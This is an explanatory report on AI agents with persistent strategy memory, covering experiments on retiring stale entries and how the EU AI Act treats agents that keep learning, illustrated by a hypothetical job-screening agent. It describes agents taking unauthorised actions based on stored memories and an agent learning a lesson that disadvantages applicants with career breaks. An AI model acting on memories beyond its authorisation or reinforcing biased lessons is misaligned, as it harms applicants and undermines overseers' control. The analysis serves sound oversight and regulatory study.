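In the tools test, an agent that could only add entries did worse than one with no memory, because it kept choosing the old tool. Retiring old entries raised its success to 0.950. The remaining failures came mostly just after the change, before the agent had enough evidence against the old entry. The test exaggerates the everyday benefit, since the gain over the add-only memory was only 0.167 when averaged over all phases, including those in which the old tool still worked.

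TEPA counts how often later results support an entry (s) or contradict it (f), and estimates its reliability as

q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

TEPA retires an entry if q falls below 0.3 after at least five results. This rule is slow to retire entries with a good record. After ten successes, q is 11/12, and it takes 25 failures to bring it below 0.3, to 11/37. TEPA therefore also retires an entry if its recent success rate falls below 0.34, once there are at least three results. If "recent" means the last three, two failures are enough. Retired entries go into an archive, and the program can restore them if the old tool starts working again.

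This is the experiment that Bronsdon cites. The tool that worked changed, so each entry was a very simple strategy, such as "use this tool for that kind of file", rather than a fact. That makes the test more relevant to strategy memory. Its main weakness is that a fixed program, not a language model, followed the stored entries. A model might notice that a tool keeps failing and try another.

In the test on facts, a language model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, answered the questions, and retiring old entries helped there too. But replacing each old fact with the newest one worked equally well (0.890). In the tools test, replacement scored 0.210, the same as keeping everything. The program can store a new fact, such as a customer's new address, as soon as it is told, but it has to discover a better strategy. The replacement method stored only successes, so as long as the program kept choosing the old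 tool, it had no new entry to replace the old one with.

Strategies also seldom contradict each other as clearly as two addresses do. To detect conflicts, TEPA needs a key for each entry, which is a label for what the entry is about. When Zhou and colleagues corrupted 20% of the keys in the tools test, success fell from 0.950 to 0.777. An entry such as "be patient with angry customers" has no obvious key. Even with perfect keys, TEPA would never retire a refund rule that kept earning high ratings.

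Retiring entries sometimes hurts. In a small test with very long histories, TEPA answered none of the questions correctly, while a memory that kept everything scored 0.350. *Ground Truth First* (2026) describes a system that filed a permanent allergy as a current health condition, then replaced it when the user caught a cold. The update rule worked as designed, but the system lost a fact that could matter for the user's safety. The paper recommends marking old entries as replaced and never erasing them.

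A record of where an entry came from doesn't show that the entry is out of date. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026), an agent has a note based on a document from day 31. A newer document withdraws the rule in the note on day 68, and the agent has to make a decision on day 79. The note and the link to its source look the same whether or not the newer document exists. A single lookup would find the newer document, but an agent with a limited number of lookups may use them on other notes.

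*When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) points out that most memory systems update only when new information comes in, so they miss changes that produce no message. If someone changes a shop's database directly, for example, the agent will keep retrieving lessons that depend on the old data. The paper also discusses WK-Drift, a benchmark in which outdated procedures lowered performance. WK-Drift's agents received explicit notice of each change, so the benchmark doesn't test whether agents can detect changes themselves.

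### Tested proposals and neglected ones

The second check, made when an agent reuses an entry, has some of the best evidence. Chen and colleagues report a test from AuthMem-Bench, a benchmark of memories that agents might mistake for permission to act. Labelling each memory with what it could authorise reduced unauthorised actions from 16.9% to 0.0% over 350 pairs of cases, though the true rate could still be almost 1%. Success on authorised tasks hardly changed (39.7% before, 40.0% after). Describing the source in ordinary sentences reduced unauthorised actions but didn't eliminate them, so the label should probably be a separate field that a program can check.

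Some evidence also supports retiring harmful skills. SafeEvolve, another system in the survey, tracks the results of each skill and stops the agent from using those with a bad record. In its tests, agents never retrieved a retired skill. The researchers didn't test whether anything derived from a retired skill still caused harm. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) uses a similar rule with a trial period. An entry becomes active after at least two recorded effects, if their average is good enough and none is negative. It becomes inactive after three negative effects in a row, and can return to the trial stage if a later test shows a benefit. This rule would catch a lesson that makes the agent fail, but again not one that makes it succeed by the wrong measure.

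Retirement in real software can work less well than published scores suggest. *StaleBench* (2026) tested two releases of one memory library and found that a common scoring method turned a nine-point difference between them into a 73-point one. The library no longer replaced outdated memories by default. A simple wrapper that used no language model improved the two releases by 18.0 and 36.7 points, so some of the benefit doesn't require an elaborate system.

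There is less evidence for before-and-after tests, full records of each change and rollback of derived entries. Chen and colleagues present their requirements for accepting a lesson as a response to known failures, and don't claim that they have been shown to work as an end-to-end defence. Nobody has measured how much performance an agent would lose by meeting all of them.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) shows how uneven the research is. It sorts 435 works on agents with lasting memory or other stored state by the operations each one covers, and a work can count under several.

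| Operation | Works | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving | 269 | 62% |
| Writing | 200 | 46% |
| Auditing | 88 | 20% |
| Forgetting | 66 | 15% |
| Rolling back | 27 | 6% |

Only 72 works deal with authority, meaning what permits stored information to influence an action. Ding and colleagues caution that their collection is incomplete, but they searched specifically for work on deletion, authority and rollback, so the true imbalance may be even greater. The share of works that cover auditing, forgetting or rollback rose from 12% in 2023 to 46% in 2026. Yet none of the 435 works reports how often an agent recovered after its memory was corrupted, or what resources the recovery took.

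## EU rules for AI systems that keep learning after release

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to assess certain AI systems before release and to assess them again after a "substantial modification". An agent with a live memory can change after every task, so companies need to know whether a new lesson counts as such a modification. The Act dates from 2024 and has no rule about agents' memories. In June 2026 the European Commission was still preparing its guidelines on modification, so the best guide is the text of the Act.

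The strictest rules cover high-risk systems, which include those that screen job applicants. The provider, the company that develops such a system and puts it on the market, must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets requirements on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, among other things. These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses that includes recruitment. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The amendment did not change the rules on modification and continued learning.

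### Is a written lesson a change to the system?

Article 3(23), on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines a substantial modification as a change to an AI system after release that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the initial assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modify its intended purpose.

A vendor could argue that a stored lesson is input data, like a new job application, and so doesn't change the system. The Act defines input data as data that a system receives or acquires and uses to produce an output, which describes a retrieved lesson quite well. It defines training data as data for fitting a system's "learnable parameters", which in a language model are the weights, and a new lesson leaves those unchanged.

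The opposite reading fits the text better. The definition concerns changes to an AI system, not to a model, and the vendor sells the model, the memory and the retrieval program as one system. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page describes continued learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out" and does not mention parameters. Recitals only help to interpret a law, but this description fits a strategy memory. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper by Daniel Schnurr for a Brussels think tank, says that changes to system prompts and to the software around an agent may also alter a system's risks. A lesson that a program repeatedly adds to the context works much like a revised prompt.

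Even on this reading, most lessons wouldn't be substantial modifications. A note that some applicants put their work history on the second page affects neither the system's compliance nor its purpose. Under a rule of thumb that CERRE derives from the EU's general guide to product rules, a change is substantial if it goes beyond what the first risk assessment covered, it adds a new kind of danger or worsens an existing one, and the product therefore needs new safeguards.

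### An agent that screens job applicants

Suppose a vendor sells an agent that ranks applicants for shop jobs. A recruiter at a retail company chooses whom to interview from the twenty highest-ranked applicants. The agent has a strategy memory with entries such as "Count work in a café as customer-service experience." The vendor has to assess the agent before selling it, but according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, providers of recruitment systems do this assessment themselves, without an outside body.

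**Frozen memory.** If the vendor freezes the memory before the assessment, the assessment covers the lessons, and the agent doesn't keep learning, so ordinary use doesn't modify it. It is less clear whether the vendor makes a substantial modification by replacing the memory with a new version that has, say, fifty more lessons. CERRE discusses a similar case, in which a human-resources department uses settings the vendor provided to change the weights of the ranking criteria and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. The system's risks may shift although its code and training data are the same, and CERRE leaves open whether this is a substantial modification. Under the definition, the answer for a new memory should depend on what the lessons do. The lesson about café work probably changes little, while "Prefer applicants without a career break" could put parents returning to work at a disadvantage.

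The retailer might also add its own entries. If these amount to a substantial modification, the retailer legally becomes the provider and has to assess the modified system. CERRE notes that the Act doesn't seem to require the retailer to tell the original vendor.

**Live memory within declared limits.** Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn, and to its performance, aren't a substantial modification if the provider "pre-determined" them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. An agent that learns only within limits the provider has declared and assessed seems to meet these conditions.

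It is unclear how specifically the vendor must determine the changes in advance. On a strict reading, it must know the changes themselves, but it can't know the wording of a lesson that the agent hasn't written yet. On a looser reading, it only has to determine the range within which the agent may change. The looser reading is more plausible, because a provider that knew exactly what its system would learn could have built that in from the start, and would hardly need the allowance. CERRE also takes this view, provided that the changes stay within the limits of the risk assessment. But the article covers performance as well as the system, so a vendor that declared which kinds of lesson the agent may write but set no limits on their effects would probably not qualify.

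If the agent's memory is live and has no limits, the vendor has determined nothing in advance, so the allowance doesn't apply. Any lesson that affects compliance is a substantial modification, and the vendor has to assess the agent again. The vendor would have a weak argument if it replied that it foresaw that the agent would learn, and that the definition excludes foreseen changes. If a general expectation of change were enough, the more demanding conditions in Article 43(4) would have no purpose.

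It is harder to tell when the modification happens. A single entry might be enough, or a hundred entries might together shift the ranking though none would alone. The text covers "a change" and has no rule for adding changes up. Without regular tests, the vendor wouldn't know that the modification had happened.

It is also hard to tell whether a change of purpose counts as a substantial modification. Suppose recruiters start asking the agent which existing employees deserve promotion, and it stores a procedure for answering. CERRE concludes that a retailer would probably be making a substantial modification if it deliberately reconfigured a screening system to handle promotions and added new data and video analysis. But the Act defines the intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as stated in its instructions, sales materials and documentation. On a literal reading, a lesson the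 agent writes for itself can't change that purpose. CERRE sees a related gap for general-purpose agents, whose effective purpose can emerge from their behaviour without anyone deciding on it, and asks the Commission for guidance.

### Feedback loops

The agent must keep meeting the high-risk requirements whether or not a lesson counts as a modification. One of these requirements, in Article 15(4), is specific to systems that continue to learn. It requires developers to eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence the input for future operations (text from artificialintelligenceact.eu).

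The screening agent could easily get into such a loop if it treats each interview invitation as a success. Suppose that one month its top twenty includes fourteen applicants with unbroken careers and six with a career break. The recruiter invites nine of the fourteen and one of the six. If she chose ten people at random, she would pick at most one with a career break about 7% of the time. The agent nevertheless writes "Prefer applicants without a career break." The next month, its top twenty includes only one person with a break, and all ten invitations go to the others. The record now shows nineteen invitations for unbroken careers and one for a career break, so the lesson looks well supported, even though the recruiter couldn't invite applicants the agent had left off the list.

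A live memory without limits would probably breach this duty. Whether a memory with declared limits complies depends on whether those limits stop the loop. A frozen memory can't reinforce itself in this way, though it may contain a biased lesson from the start. It's unclear how much "as far as possible" requires, since a vendor could always reduce the risk further by freezing the memory. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find legal shortcomings in Article 15 and note that researchers had previously paid little attention to robustness and cybersecurity.

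The July amendment lets companies that use high-risk systems process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases. Previously, only providers could do this. The new provision mentions cases where outputs influence later inputs.

### Logs and human oversight

High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, these include events that help to identify a possible substantial modification. For a live memory, this should cover every added, edited or deleted entry. The article doesn't specify whether the log must also contain the text of each entry and a record of which entries the agent received before ranking an applicant, but an investigator who lacked either could hardly tell why the ranking had changed. Article 19 requires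 providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. If the text of old entries counts as part of the log, a vendor that used Claude's memory stores would need to export it, because the stores keep the versions of a deleted file for only 30 days.

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. A more detailed paragraph, reproduced by activemind.legal, adds that overseers should be able to interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. They should also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

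The recruiter can override the shortlist but in practice sees only twenty applicants, so the vendor should also let her see a sample of those the agent ranked lower. A stop button halts the agent without removing what it has learned. Letting her read the memory entries helps, but the experiments on faithful use suggest that the entries often won't explain a particular ranking. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73* page adds that, where appropriate, a system should have built-in constraints that it can't override. For a live memory within declared limits, the natural way to do this is to store the limits where the agent has no permission to write.

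### Agents already on sale in December 2027

An exemption for older systems could matter a great deal for live memories. If a vendor starts selling the screening agent before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules apply to it only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

A vendor could argue that the design consists of the model, the update rule and the retrieval program, so the memory could change every day for years while the design stayed the same. The amendment's recital 39 gives this some support by extending the exemption to every unit of the same type and model once a single unit is on the market. Two retailers' agents would be units of the same type even after their memories had diverged. But the recital was evidently written for products that stay as they were when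 sold, and a memory that has changed how the agent ranks people has arguably changed its design in the relevant sense. The vendor's argument seems slightly stronger on the wording, so the Commission has good reason to address the point before the deadline. Even if the vendor is right, a new underlying model might end the exemption.

### What a change control plan would have to specify

The United States has a more developed version of the allowance in Article 43(4), but only for medical devices. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with its application to market a device. The plan describes the intended changes, their risks, and how the manufacturer will test and introduce them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

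The main difference for the screening agent is that the vendor of a recruitment system in the EU assesses its own limits, whereas the FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan. CERRE points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the initial assessment, and a broad definition means fewer later changes need a new assessment. A vendor might declare that the agent may learn anything that improves hiring. Such a declaration should fail because the vendor must also assess the changes in advance, but an authority might only find out after a complaint.

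Annex IV of the Act asks for a detailed description of the pre-determined changes and of the technical means of keeping the system compliant. For the screening agent's memory, an invented plan might look like this:

| Subject | Rule in the plan |
|---|---|
| Permitted lessons | How to read applications and recognise equivalent experience, but no new ranking criteria |
| Source of lessons | Recruiters' written corrections, but not interview invitations |
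| Use of lessons | At most three per application, in the wording that passed the tests |
| Fairness limit | Shortlisting rates for applicants with and without career breaks differ by at most five percentage points |
| Accuracy limit | At least 85% agreement with experienced recruiters on a fixed set of applications |
| If a test fails | Return to the last approved memory and stop learning until someone has investigated |
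| Outside the plan | A new underlying model, other kinds of job, decisions about promotion |

The plan needs limits on results because limits on wording are easy to get around, even by accident. "Treat experience from the last two years as the most relevant" looks like advice on reading an application, but it disadvantages people with career breaks. The plan also has to specify how many applicants to test. If about 30% of applicants reach the shortlist and the vendor tests 100 from each group, the difference between the two rates has a standard error of √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7/100), or 6.5 percentage points, which is too large to enforce a five-point limit. With 2,000 from each group, the standard error falls to about 1.4 points.

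A change control plan for one system can also overlook how updates affect other systems that use its output. CERRE gives the example of a hospital system that scores patients' risk before surgery. An update made under such a plan improves its accuracy for elderly patients, but the systems that advise on anaesthesia and watch for complications use the same scores, and may now receive values outside the range their makers tested. Likewise, if another program used the screening agent's scores to schedule interviews, the agent's plan should include a test of that program.

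Finally, the vendor should compare each new memory with the one it originally assessed, as well as with last month's. CERRE wants routine updates to stay outside the modification rules so that companies aren't discouraged from improving their systems. (Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the members that gave support or input to the series, though CERRE states that its research is independent.) But it also suggests that the Commission consider periodic checks of whether many small updates add up to a substantial modification, though it warns of the extra work. That work seems acceptable for the screening agent, because the vendor does the assessment itself and the EU's product guide doesn't require it to repeat tests on anything the changes didn't affect.
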